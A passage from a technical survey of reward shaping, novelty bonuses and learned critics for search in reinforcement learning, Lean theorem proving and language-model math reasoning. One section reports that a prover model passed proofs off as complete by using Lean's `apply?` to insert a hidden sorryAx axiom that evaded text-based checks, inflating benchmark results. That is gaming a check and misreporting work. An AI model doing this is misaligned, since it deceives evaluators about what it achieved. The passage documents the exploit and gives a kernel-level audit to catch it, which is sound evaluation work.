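$$F'_t = F_t - \sum_{i=0}^{t} \gamma^{i-t} F_i\, m_{t,i}$$

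where $F_i$ is the original bonus at step $i$ and $m_{t,i}$ is the share of it that the program repays at step $t$. The program must repay every bonus exactly once, and never before receiving it. The factor $\gamma^{i-t}$ acts like interest and makes up for the discount on later rewards. Every path's total return is then the same as it was without bonuses.

If the program spends ten steps in the corridor, it receives 1.0 in bonuses and a penalty of 1.27 on the last step. After 50 steps, the bonuses total 5 and the penalty is 22.8. Such a large penalty at the end could make learning difficult. GRM can instead offset each 0.1 bonus with a penalty of 0.17 ten steps later. Without a delay, the penalty would cancel each bonus immediately and leave nothing to encourage exploration.

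The proof doesn't cover bonuses that depend on future actions, so it excludes most "empowerment" rewards, which encourage a program to keep its options open. Bahrpeyma adds that GRM applies only to tasks divided into episodes.

A planner with a limited horizon may also stop searching before a bonus is repaid. In the two-door example with a horizon of 20 steps, if the program repays each bonus after 12 steps, the corridor appears to be worth 0.61, and the planner chooses the goal at 0.63. With a delay of 13 steps, the corridor appears to be worth 0.68, and the planner chooses it instead. PBIM would not prevent this if the episode lasted longer than 20 steps. The designer would have to use a short delay or subtract the outstanding debt from the leaf values.

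### Potentials over what the program has learned

Lidayan and colleagues instead redefine the state. In a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, a state includes both the program's physical situation and its entire history $h$, which determines its beliefs about the world. Shaping can then use a potential over histories:

$$F(h_t) = \gamma\,\phi(h_t) - \phi(h_{t-1})$$

For example, $\phi(h)$ could be the number of different squares the program has visited. With a discount of 0.99 and 50 squares visited so far, a step to a new square earns 0.49 and a step to a familiar one earns −0.50.

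When a state includes both a program's physical situation and its experience so far, its value can be divided into two parts. The value of opportunity is what the physical situation would be worth given only the program's initial beliefs, and the value of information is how much the program's experience adds. Finding that part of a maze is empty has a positive value of information because the program can then search the rest. Watching a noisy TV adds to the program's experience but doesn't increase its future reward, so its value of information is zero. A prediction-error bonus goes wrong because it treats these two experiences alike.

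The standard shaping proof also applies to these larger states, but it shows only that shaping preserves the best way of learning, not the best final behaviour. To preserve the final behaviour, Lidayan and colleagues also require the potential to be bounded and never to decrease, so it must eventually level off. The shaping reward is then nearly the same on every step, whatever the program does, so the program no longer gains by watching the TV. They converted a prediction-error bonus to this form. In Mountain Car, where a weak car must build up speed to climb a hill, a potential of this kind improved exploration without distorting the final policy.

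Each node in a search tree corresponds to one history, so a planner can use a history-dependent potential directly. Over a limited horizon, this potential acts as a leaf value, just as an ordinary one does.

### How the bonuses changed behaviour

Forbes and colleagues report that PBIM and GRM kept programs from settling on a bad policy in two small grid worlds, MiniGrid's DoorKey map and Cliff Walking, and sometimes sped up training. In *Minding Motivation*, Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at how such programs behave. They trained programs on five MiniGrid maps with a visit-count bonus, a prediction-error bonus or a bonus for random action choices (entropy), each with and without GRM, and ran every combination ten times. These programs learned a policy and did no tree search.

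The bonuses helped most where the reward was hardest to find. On the largest map, only programs with a visit-count bonus learned the task. They did so in four of ten runs without GRM and six of ten with it. On a smaller DoorKey map, programs without any bonus failed in two of ten runs, and every bonus led to earlier success. But in FourRooms, nearly all the bonuses lowered the average reward. Programs with entropy or prediction-error bonuses spent too long exploring inside rooms.

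Villalobos-Arias and colleagues measured changes in behaviour by comparing how often each program visited each square with how often a program trained without a bonus visited it. A divergence of 0 means the visit patterns are identical, and 2 means they don't overlap. Each table cell gives the divergence without GRM, then with it.

| Bonus | DoorKey (small) | Empty room | FourRooms | RedBlueDoors |
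|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit count | 0.40 → 0.37 | 0.42 → 0.79 | 0.62 → 0.72 | 0.50 → 0.61 |
| Entropy | 0.43 → 0.48 | 0.77 → 0.78 | 0.84 → 0.67 | 0.99 → 0.55 |
| Prediction error | 0.31 → 0.49 | 0.27 → 0.32 | 0.76 → 0.74 | 0.77 → 0.63 |

GRM brought behaviour closer to the baseline in five of the twelve cases and moved it further away in seven. This is consistent with the proof, under which the same policies remain optimal but a program may not find one in the available time. Greater divergence can also reflect better behaviour, because the baseline programs often took inefficient routes. In the empty room, GRM with the entropy bonus diverged from the baseline by 0.78 because it had learned the best route.

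The rewards are therefore a better guide than the divergence, and they were mixed too. In RedBlueDoors, where the program must open two doors in the right order, it succeeded in all ten runs with the plain visit-count bonus, but came close to the best policy in only seven runs with GRM. In FourRooms, the program with GRM and visit counts rarely went near the goal on the map that Villalobos-Arias and colleagues examined. Part of the difference may come from the bonus weights, which they tuned separately. On these two maps, the visit-count bonus had a weight of 1 without GRM, but 0.1 and 0.05 with it.

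## Rewards for new states and partial progress in theorem proving

A novelty bonus in a grid world can change what a program ends up doing, but in formal theorem proving a bad bonus should only waste effort, because a separate program checks every finished proof. The search still needs a substitute signal, because the reward for proving the theorem arrives only when the proof is complete.

### Proof search in Lean

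Lean is a programming language for stating theorems and proving them step by step. Each step is a command called a tactic. After every tactic, Lean displays the tactic state, which lists the available facts and the remaining goals. To prove that $n^2 + n$ is even, for example, one tactic can split the problem into the cases where $n$ is even and where $n$ is odd. This leaves two goals, and further tactics must prove both. When no goals remain, Lean's kernel, a small program at the core of the system, checks the whole proof.

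The objective reward is 1 for a complete proof that Lean accepts and 0 for anything else. The search ends when it finds such a proof, and until then every branch has an average score of zero, so UCT chooses branches by visit counts alone.

Two common benchmarks are miniF2F, with 244 test problems at the level of high-school competitions, and PutnamBench, with about 660 problems from a university competition.

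### RMaxTS

*DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (Xin, Ren and colleagues, 2024) gives its search a reward for reaching new tactic states. Its 7-billion-parameter language model writes whole proofs instead of single tactics. The search method, RMaxTS, repeats four steps.

1. It selects a node in the tree, which doesn't have to be a leaf.
2. The model writes the rest of the proof from that node, with the current tactic state in its prompt.
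3. Lean checks the result. If the proof is correct, the search stops. Otherwise, the program cuts the proof at the first error and adds the states that the successful tactics reached. If two tactics lead to the same state, they share a node.
4. The attempt earns a reward of 1 if it added at least one new node and 0 if it did not. The search backs this reward up the path.

The internal reward therefore depends only on novelty, so a branch's average score measures how often attempts through it reach new states, not how likely it is to contain a proof.

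New states become harder to find as the tree grows, so old successes are a poor guide to where the next ones will be. RMaxTS therefore gives recent attempts more weight. For a branch with $n$ visits and rewards $R_1, \dots, R_n$, it computes

$$W = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \gamma^{\,n-t} R_t, \qquad N = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t$$

with $\gamma = 0.99$, and follows the branch with the highest

$$\frac{W}{N} + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln \sum N}{N}}$$

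where the sum inside the logarithm runs over all branches at the node. This discount applies to successive visits, unlike the usual discount on later steps of a path.

Suppose a branch produced a new state on each of its first 200 visits and nothing new on the next 100. Its ordinary average is still 0.67, but its discounted average is 0.33. After another 200 visits with no new states, the ordinary average is 0.40 and the discounted average is 0.04.

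### How much the novelty reward helped

Xin and colleagues compared RMaxTS with plain sampling, in which the same model writes every proof from the beginning. With 3,200 attempts per problem on miniF2F, RMaxTS proved 55.0% of the problems and plain sampling proved 54.9%. With 16 runs of 6,400 attempts each, RMaxTS proved 62.7% and plain sampling 60.2%, a difference of six problems.

They also removed parts of the method one at a time.

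| Version | 4 × 6,400 attempts | 16 × 6,400 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 58.4% | 60.2% |
| Tree search without the novelty reward | 58.2% | 61.1% |
| Novelty reward without discounting | 58.6% | 60.7% |
| Full method without tactic states in the prompt | 58.4% | 61.1% |
| Full RMaxTS | 59.6% | 62.7% |

At the larger budget, the novelty reward accounts for 1.6 percentage points, or four problems, and it helped only in combination with discounting. Leaving the tactic state out of the prompt lowered the result by as much as removing the reward did, so better information for the model mattered about as much as better guidance for the search. A difference of four problems is small, and Xin and colleagues give no measure of variation at this budget. They do report standard deviations at the smaller budget, where the full method's lead of 1.4 points over tree search without the reward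 is about twice the larger of the two deviations.

### How trivial states can absorb the search

A new tactic state may not bring the proof any closer to completion. In Lean, a prover can add the fact that 1 + 1 = 2 to the list of known facts, then 2 + 2 = 4, and so on. Each addition creates a state that is new to the search. Merging identical states doesn't help, because each state has a different list of facts.

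Suppose one branch adds a trivial fact on every visit. Another contains the difficult step that the proof needs, and attempts there reach a new state only one time in ten. By the formula above, the difficult branch gets about seven visits, then none for as long as the trivial branch keeps producing new states. The discounted visit counts level off near 100, so the logarithm stops growing and the exploration term never brings the search back to the difficult branch. With undiscounted statistics, the difficult branch would get about 20 of the first 6,400 visits. Discounting lets the search leave an exhausted branch quickly, but it gives less protection against a branch that never runs out of trivial new states.

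In practice, the language model limits this problem. Because it was trained on correct proofs, it is unlikely to generate long runs of pointless facts, and a branch's score falls once the model starts repeating itself.

A misleading bonus can make a game-playing planner choose a worse move. In theorem proving it can only waste attempts, because a prover returns an answer only if Lean accepts a complete proof. The prover may use up its budget on trivial facts and leave the theorem unproved, but those facts can't make Lean accept a false proof.

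### Counting proved conjectures

A more selective approach rewards the search for proving something on the way. Zimmer, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Bourbaki*, let a language model propose its own subgoals, which they call conjectures. Each is a precise Lean statement, so Lean can check its proof even while the main theorem remains open. The system keeps a stack of goals and always works on the most recent one. Its reward at each step is

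$$R(s_t, g_0) + \lambda R(s_t, g_t)$$

where $g_0$ is the original theorem, $g_t$ is the current subgoal, and $R$ is 1 if the goal is solved and 0 otherwise. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much subgoals count. In their implementation, the value of a state combines the number of proved conjectures with measures of the proof's depth. There is no learned critic, meaning a model trained to judge unfinished proofs.

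Every conjecture that earns a reward is true, but it may be useless. A proof of 2 + 2 = 4 counts as much as a proof of the key inequality, and the final proof need not use either. Making $\lambda$ small doesn't solve this, because the first term is zero for every unfinished proof, and the subgoals alone determine which unfinished branch has the higher reward. A smaller $\lambda$ only makes the exploration term relatively stronger. Rewarding depth has a similar weakness, because a proof can get deeper by going in the wrong direction.

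With 128 attempts per problem, Bourbaki raised the number of PutnamBench problems that DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proved from 15 to 23, out of 658. The model alone needed 1,024 attempts to reach 23. With a weaker model called STP, Bourbaki added one problem at each of two attempt limits. Combining two models and using 512 attempts brought the total to 26. Zimmer and colleagues did not test the search with a different reward, so the gain could come from the tree search or the subgoals themselves instead of from counting conjectures.

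### Points for compiling and a language model as judge

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IneqAgent*, combine handwritten rules with a language model's judgment. Their system proves inequalities by adding lemmas (intermediate results) one at a time and can call algebra programs that produce exact proofs for some polynomial inequalities. A solved theorem earns 1 and a failed step earns 0. For a valid but unfinished proof, the reward is

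$$0.5\, r_{\text{Lean}} + 0.5\, r_{\text{LLM}}$$

The Lean-based score gives 0.35 points if the unfinished proof compiles, 0.10 if its text has changed, and 0.05 for each new line that introduces a lemma or similar step, up to 0.20. It subtracts 0.04 for each remaining gap, up to 0.20, and another 0.18 for each gap the step added, up to 0.30. The other half comes from a language model that compares the proofs before and after the step. The model is instructed to score real progress and ignore longer text or cosmetic changes.

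The table applies these rules to three possible steps in a proof that starts with one gap. The judge's scores are assumed, with 0 for no progress and 0.25 for a small credible step.

| Step | Lean-based score | Judge's score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove four trivial facts | 0.61 | 0 | 0.305 |
| Prove one useful lemma | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.355 |
| Prove one useful lemma and split the remaining goal into two cases | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.245 |

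The handwritten score ranks the trivial facts first. A good judge ranks the single lemma above them but still ranks the case split below them, even though the proof may need that split. IneqAgent also lowers the priority of a branch after repeated attempts without progress. Trivial facts avoid this penalty too, because any changed proof that compiles and remains open counts as progress.

He and colleagues tested the tree search and the algebra programs separately on 186 inequalities, but did not test the mixture of rewards. An agent with neither solved 168 problems. Adding either one alone raised this to 170, and the full system solved 175. Tree search alone had a larger effect on cost, cutting the average for a solved problem from 4.7 to 2.2 US cents.

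### A critic combined with Lean's verdict

*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, August 2026) describes a search over proof plans written in ordinary language. The search uses one language model in three roles.

- The decomposer proposes four possible next steps for a plan.
- The generator writes complete Lean proofs that follow each extended plan.
- The critic rates each proposed step from 0 to 100. The program averages five ratings and divides by 100.

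The reward is the critic's score plus the share of the generated proofs that compile. Lean's error messages never enter the model's prompt. The search makes only four expansions per problem, so a budget of 32 attempts means two proofs for each of 16 plans.

The table shows the percentage of miniF2F problems proved, averaged over five runs. Goedel-Prover-V2-8B is another open model.

| Method | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, 32 attempts | Same model, 64 | Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, 32 attempts | Same model, 64 |
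|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 75.2% | 76.3% | 82.4% | 83.3% |
| Search with critic only | 73.7% | 74.2% | 81.6% | 82.5% |
| Search with critic and Lean | 77.1% | 79.3% | 84.2% | 85.6% |

The search did worse than plain sampling in all four comparisons when its only reward was the critic's score, but better in all four when Lean's verdict was added. Vamshi and Yang did not test a search that used only Lean's verdict.

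The gain of 2.6 to 5.1 points is hard to explain. Every generated proof is an attempt at the whole theorem, so the Lean part of the reward is zero until one succeeds, and by then the problem is solved. Until then, both versions of the search have the same rewards and should find proofs equally often. The gain must therefore come from some other difference between the versions, so it is weak evidence that the Lean reward guides the search well.

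The critic's quality matters. With Goedel-Prover-V2-8B in the other two roles and 32 attempts, using DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B as the critic raised the success rate from 84.2% to 86.1%, while using Kimina-Prover lowered it to 82.7%.

### Proofs that compile without proving the theorem

Vamshi and Yang also found a fault in the supposedly exact part of the reward. Lean lets people leave a gap in an unfinished proof by writing `sorry`, which makes Lean assume the missing part through an axiom called `sorryAx`. Programs that evaluate provers therefore reject any proof that contains `sorry`, usually by scanning the text and Lean's messages.

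The tactic `apply?` can get around this scan. It searches Lean's library for a theorem that fits the current goal. Under certain conditions, it fills the gap with `sorryAx` without reporting a `sorry`. The proof then compiles and passes the scan, although part of it is missing. DeepSeek's researchers reported in 2025 that DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B exploited this behaviour in Lean 4.9.0. Vamshi and Yang found that the exploit still worked in Lean 4.15.0.

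In one example, the model appears to prove a Putnam problem by induction. In the general step, the proof tries several tactics that fail, then calls `apply?`. The proof does not compile without that call.

To find such cases, they ran Lean's `#print axioms` command on every successful proof by all three models on all four benchmarks. The command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including `sorryAx`, no matter how the proof is written. The table shows the effect on DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B's results for 659 PutnamBench problems.

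| Method | Attempts | Solved before audit | Solved after audit | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 32 | 13 | 9 | 31% |
| Plain sampling | 128 | 18 | 10 | 44% |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 | 41% |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 | 43% |

Without the audit, quadrupling the attempts appears to give plain sampling five more solutions, but only one is real. Tree search still beats plain sampling after the audit.

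Vamshi and Yang do not blame the search for the invalid proofs. Tree search produced more of them, but it also produced more valid ones, and at 128 attempts the audit removed almost the same share of proofs from both methods. In principle, the reward could still make the problem worse. Invalid and valid proofs receive the same reward, so the search may use its remaining attempts on the branch where the trick worked.

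Vamshi and Yang found no invalid proofs among the other two models' successes, and none from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B on the other three benchmarks. A prover's developers therefore can't rely on clean results from other models or benchmarks, so Vamshi and Yang call for kernel-level audits, which check what the final theorem depends on rather than what its text looks like. The audit adds only one command to a proof that already compiles, but it doesn't check whether the formal statement expresses the intended theorem.

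The finding also casts some doubt on Bourbaki's results, which used the same DeepSeek model on PutnamBench. Zimmer and colleagues noticed that their models used `apply?` and responded by letting the model complete the rest of the proof without tree search. They counted a proof as correct if it completed the goal and passed Lean's type check, but they do not mention checking which axioms it used. They used a later version of Lean, so it is unclear whether their counts include such proofs.

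### Critics trained on earlier proofs

A learned critic can estimate how close an unfinished proof is to completion, much as a value network evaluates a Go position. *HunyuanProver* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2024) trains a critic to predict the number of tactics still needed. Exact numbers are hard to predict, so the model narrows the range in stages. On a scale of 1 to 8, for example, it would reach 6 by choosing 5 to 8, then 5 to 6, then 6, though the actual scale runs to 64.

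They used this critic to score unfinished proofs in best-first search, where their baseline used the model's confidence in its own tactics. The critic raised the success rate on miniF2F from 64.75% to 68.44%, or from 158 problems to 167. With the critic, the search found more long proofs but took more steps on some of the easiest theorems. Li and colleagues warn that bias or misjudgment in the critic can harm best-first search, because the search expands each node only once and uses no other guidance.

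A critic added much less in Reap, which Wang, Ren and colleagues presented in *REAP* (November 2026). Reap runs MCTS inside Lean with Reaper-1, a small model with 1.7 billion parameters. The model proposes tactics, and its value head, an extra output trained on successful proofs, estimates how many more tactics the proof needs. If a tactic leaves several independent goals, Reap uses the estimate for the hardest unsolved one, since the proof must close them all.

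To test the value head, Wang and colleagues replaced all its predictions with zero and changed nothing else. With 32 searches per problem and up to 8,192 simulations per search, Reap solved 193 of the 244 miniF2F problems without the value head and 195 with it. On the 193 problems that both versions solved, the value head shortened the average proof from 17.4 tactics to 16.5.

Other parts of the system mattered more than the value head. Replacing the program that suggests relevant library theorems with an older, rule-based one reduced the number of solved problems from 195 to 165. With the budget cut to 512 simulations, the system still solved 188. When a model has already learned to propose good tactics, a critic may add little. Reap's model had also trained on proofs found by searches that used the value head, so the test doesn't show how well the system would have done without ever using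 a value head.

### Shorter proofs that take longer to check

Reap's value head also has a misspecified target. Each tactic has a cost of 1, however much work it does, so combining several operations into one tactic lowers a proof's cost without reducing the work. Lean's `<;>` symbol allows this by running a second tactic on every goal that the first one leaves. Late in training, the researchers strengthened the preference for such combined tactics by keeping only the successful proofs with the lowest estimated cost, at most two per theorem.

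The table compares three stages of training. The first three rows cover proofs of the 151 miniF2F problems that the model solved at every stage, and the last two cover all the tactics it tried on the benchmark.

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Fourth stage | Fifth stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average actions per proof | 21.7 | 11.2 | 5.2 |
| Median characters per action | 19 | 23 | 66 |
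| Actions containing `<;>` | 2.9% | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Median time to run an action | 12.0 ms | 15.2 ms | 43.2 ms |
| Total time Lean spent running actions | 699 hours | 1,067 hours | 805 hours |

Between the fourth and fifth stages, the number of actions Lean ran fell by two thirds, but the time it spent on them fell by only a quarter. Some of the improvement was real, since the later model solved four more problems and, in one example, its proof dropped many repeated algebraic rearrangements. But counting actions overstates the saving. Wang and colleagues suggest including running time or the length of the generated text in the cost.

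### Where provers stand

The system with the strongest result in this group uses a learned critic. *Aristotle* (2025), a report by the Harmonic team, describes a system that produced machine-checked solutions to five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. A separate program handles plane geometry outside Lean. In the search for Lean proofs, a large language model both proposes tactics and estimates values. Another part of the system writes informal proofs, breaks them into lemmas, and revises the list of lemmas when some remain unproved.

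Aristotle also searches for a proof that a goal is false. If it finds one, it can safely abandon that branch, whatever the critic's estimate. This addresses a weakness in rewards for partial progress, which measure what the prover has established but not whether the remaining goal can be proved. The system also rejects any proof that depends on `sorryAx`.

Much smaller open models now do well on miniF2F. Using Vamshi and Yang's search, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B proved 87.1% of the problems with 256 attempts. Reaper-1 reached 79.9% with less than a quarter as many parameters. The differences between such models are clearer on PutnamBench. Goedel-Prover-V2-8B solved 36 of its 659 problems with tree search and 128 attempts, compared with 22 by plain sampling.

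Small differences between published scores mean little, because the version of Lean's library can affect them more than the search method does. Vamshi and Yang cite a test in which the larger Goedel model proved 90% of miniF2F with one version and 80% with a later one.

General-purpose models have also reduced the need for a specialized search. He et al. compared IneqAgent with Codex, a coding agent that had access to Lean but not to IneqAgent's search or algebra programs. When model use was limited to 5 cents per problem, IneqAgent solved more inequalities than Codex with all four language models. With no cost limit but a two-hour limit per problem, IneqAgent solved more than Codex with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the same number with GPT-5.5, and fewer with Qwen3.8-Flash and Kimi-K3.

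## Learned step scores in mathematical reasoning by language models

Lean can check a formal proof, but language models do much of their mathematics in ordinary language, where no program can reliably check whether a step is valid. A search over such solutions usually relies on a trained model to score them. Wrong scores can waste search effort. The system often also uses these scores to choose its final answer, so a wrong score can make it return a wrong answer even when it has already found a right one.

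### Reasoning as a tree of text

In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) treat a solution as a path through a tree whose root is the problem. Each action adds one reasoning step, usually a sentence or a short paragraph, and each state contains the problem and the steps so far. The objective reward is 1 for a correct answer reached by valid steps and 0 otherwise. This reward isn't available during the search, because the correct answer is unknown. The search also can't list every possible step, so it samples a few from the language model.

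Two kinds of learned scorer substitute for the reward. A process reward model (PRM) scores whether a step is correct. An outcome value model (OVM) estimates whether the path will end in the correct answer. Suppose a problem gives $x + 1/x = 3$ and asks for $x^2 + 1/x^2$. Squaring both sides quickly gives the answer, 7. Solving for $x$ first is also valid, but it introduces square roots and more chances for error. An ideal PRM would score both steps as correct, while an ideal OVM would give squaring the higher score.

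In practice the two overlap because of how developers train PRMs. Labeling each step by hand is expensive, and Math-Shepherd, a widely used PRM, was trained on automatic labels instead. Its developers had a language model continue each unfinished solution several times and scored the latest step by the share of continuations that reached the known answer. This share measures the chance of success more than the step's validity. Cinquin and colleagues likewise use their PRM to estimate whether an unfinished solution can still succeed, which makes its score a heuristic value.

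The studies compare several ways to use a scorer.

- *Repeated sampling* writes many complete solutions independently and doesn't need a scorer. Researchers often measure its coverage, the share of problems for which at least one solution has the correct answer.
- *Best-of-N* also writes $N$ complete solutions, then returns the one with the highest score.
- *Beam search* scores unfinished solutions after every step. With a width of 4 and six continuations of each, it generates 24 candidates, keeps the best four and permanently discards the other 20.

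Beam search can make a bad choice at every step, whereas best-of-N chooses only once, after all the solutions are complete.

### An early lead that turns into a deficit

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared beam search with repeated sampling on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (harder competition problems). The experiments used two language models with about 7 billion parameters each, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B.

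Beam search with a PRM led by more than 20 percentage points on GSM8K when each method returned a single solution, but it trailed by about 5 points on GSM8K and nearly 30 on MATH when each returned 32. Generating more candidates at each step didn't solve the problem and sometimes made it worse.

Yu and colleagues attribute the reversal to the scorer. In search guided by an OVM, 77% to 89% of the failures occurred because the search discarded every valid path, after which it could only extend wrong ones. They did not measure this for PRMs.

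Repeated sampling can't fail this way. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, at least one of 32 attempts succeeds more than 99.99% of the time. A beam search with a 3% chance of discarding every valid path at each of ten selections loses 26% of problems. Widening the beam to return more solutions helps only if it lowers that 3%, and it helps little if the scorer makes the same mistake about all the valid paths.

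The title of the journal version, *On the Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Beam Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), limits the claim to beam search. This restriction is sensible because a search that doesn't permanently discard paths can return to one that was scored too low.

### Why more candidates can make selection worse

The highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, work out what this means for a pool of $n$ candidates with only one correct step. Each score is the step's true quality plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the correct step is better than the others by $\Delta$. The best score among the $n-1$ wrong steps exceeds their true quality by about

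$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(n-1)}$$

The correct step gets no such boost on average, because it has only one score. The boost becomes larger than the gap $\Delta$ once the pool exceeds

$$\hat n = 1 + e^{\Delta^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

The limit is about 8 candidates if the gap is twice the noise and about 91 if it is three times the noise, so a modest improvement in the scorer allows a much wider search.

To test this, Dalal and colleagues ran beam search on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. They compared the Math-Shepherd PRM with perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. Perplexity needs no extra training, but it rewards fluent text whether or not it is correct. With a beam of width $k$, the search chose from $k^2$ candidates at each step. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at widths 1 and 4.

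| Language model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | PRM, width 1 | PRM, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 51.2 |

The PRM helped all three models, and perplexity helped none. The two declines with perplexity are only about 1.5 and 1.2 standard errors, so they are weak evidence that wider search does harm. Width 4 was the largest that Dalal and colleagues had the resources to test, so they did not find the point where the PRM stops helping.

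Very small differences in score can decide which path a search selects. On one biology question, the search rejected a path to the correct answer, scored −3.0496, in favour of a path to a wrong one, scored −3.0405. Across 2,770 selections in biology, the top two candidates' scores were less than 0.1 apart in 44.3% of cases. Measuring these margins doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so a designer can easily use them as a warning that a scorer is too noisy for a wide beam.

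The formula doesn't fully explain why accuracy would fall, because it assumes that there is only one correct candidate, however many wrong ones are added. If instead every new candidate has the same chance of being correct and all scores are equally noisy, a higher score always makes a step more likely to be correct, so choosing from a larger pool can't lower accuracy. Accuracy can fall only if the very highest scores come disproportionately from wrong steps.

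A few badly overrated steps are enough to mislead the search. Suppose half of all candidate steps are correct and score 0.8. Most of the wrong ones score 0.3, but one in 20 of them scores 0.9.

| Candidates | Chance of choosing a correct step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 73% |
| 4 | 85% |
| 8 | 81% |
| 16 | 67% |
| 32 | 44% |

As the number of candidates grows, the main danger shifts from having no correct candidate to having an incorrect one that the scorer overrates. These errors affect only 2.5% of candidates, so this scorer would look excellent in a test on randomly chosen steps. Search finds the exceptions because it favors high scores, just as KataGo's search led it into ring positions that its network overrated.

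*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) describes the same failure, in which the search picks a partial line of reasoning that can't lead to a solution, although better ones are available. According to its analysis, the risk depends on the scorer's uncertainty, the width of the search, the length of the reasoning and how often the language model proposes a good step.

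### Scores are most reliable at the end

Cinquin and colleagues tested a wider range of search methods with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and a PRM from the same family. The table shows average accuracy over 23 sets of mathematical problems.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| At least one of eight solutions correct (coverage) | 79.8% |
| Best-of-8, using the score of the last step | 72.7% |
| Beam search, width 4 | 71.9% |
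| Most common answer among eight solutions | 71.4% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |
| Greedy choice among 20 candidates per step | 71.2% |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% |

No tree search beat best-of-8, although the tree searches generated much more text. The 7-point gap between best-of-8 and coverage shows that the language model often wrote a correct solution that the PRM did not rank first.

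Trying harder to maximise the PRM's scores didn't help either. When the greedy method chose from 20 candidates per step instead of 6, its accuracy went from 71.6% to 71.2%. Cinquin and colleagues also designed a method that keeps sampling a step until the expected improvement in its score no longer justifies another sample. Its two versions reached 70.5% and 71.4%, both significantly worse than best-of-8.

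Even best-of-8 depends on how the designer combines the step scores. The last score, the average, the minimum and the product all gave about 72%. Adding up the scores gave 67.6%, probably because a sum favours long solutions. Taking the highest score, which ignores a bad step as long as another looks good, gave 68.8%.

The PRM's scores were less informative earlier in a solution. Their correlation with the correctness of the answer was about 0.5 near the end and about 0.37 ten steps earlier, a drop from 25% to 14% of variance explained. The correlation was higher on GSM8K and MATH, which the PRM had trained on, than on the other problem sets, but about 30 steps from the end it was similarly low for both groups.

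This pattern helps explain why Monte Carlo tree search remained effective. In this version, each simulation adds a step, and the language model then writes the rest of the solution. The PRM scores only the finished solution, so an early step gets a high value only if the solutions that follow from it score well. This avoids the PRM's least reliable judgments but requires a complete solution for every simulation.

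Monte Carlo tree search also did better than its average suggests. Across the 23 sets, it did not differ significantly from best-of-8. Choosing the most common answer was significantly worse than best-of-8, even though its average was slightly higher than tree search's. The test compares methods set by set, so a few poor results probably pulled down tree search's average.

Greedy best-first search has the opposite weakness, because it constantly compares the scores of early steps with those of late ones. A short partial solution contains few mistakes to notice, so it may outscore a nearly complete one and keep drawing the search back towards the root. This search reached fewer finished solutions than best-of-8, while the other tree searches reached about as many.

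Cinquin and colleagues tried to correct for depth, but this raised accuracy only to 48.1%. They intended the correction to favour deeper states, but the formula they give multiplies the score by the number of steps still allowed, which favours shallow ones. So the result doesn't show whether a correction that favours deeper states would work.

### Estimating when a score is unreliable

If a few overrated steps cause most of the damage, it would help to know which scores are uncertain. One approach trains a value model to give a range of plausible values instead of a single number. The search draws a random value from each candidate's range and keeps the candidates with the highest draws, so an underrated path with an uncertain value may still be kept. On GSM8K, this raised coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of 16 sampled answers is correct, from 85.8% to 90.5%. The system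 would still have to pick out the correct answer.

*Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2026) estimates the uncertainty of existing PRMs by scoring each step several times, randomly switching off parts of the network each time, and measuring how much the scores vary. In one search, Math-Shepherd scored a step with a calculation error at 0.85 and a correct step at 0.76, but the wrong step had the higher variance, 0.032 compared with 0.001.

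Song and colleagues' method gives extra scoring passes to uncertain candidates that could compete with the best reliable one. It then divides the next continuations among all candidates, giving more to those with higher average scores. Scoring a step once takes 32 milliseconds and writing one takes 571, so seven scoring passes take about 40% as long as writing a new step. Song and colleagues include this scoring time when they compare methods.

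They tested 15 combinations of language model and PRM on 500 MATH problems, with budgets from 4 to 256 candidate paths. Averaged over all combinations and budgets, best-of-N solved 64.1%, beam search 64.6%, and the strongest earlier method, DORA, 68.8%. Their method solved 70.6% with fixed settings and 72.4% with a trained controller that adjusts the settings during the search. Removing the uncertainty estimates from the fixed version lowered its accuracy by 2 to 7 points in the three combinations where they tried this.

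The theory behind the method is less convincing, because Song and colleagues' proof that errors accumulate more slowly assumes that the PRM's scores are correct on average. If the wrong step's average score really is about 0.85, extra passes only measure that inflated average more precisely. With their settings, the wrong step would get 61% of the continuations and the correct one 39%. The method would keep the correct path without detecting the error, because it divides continuations between the two steps.

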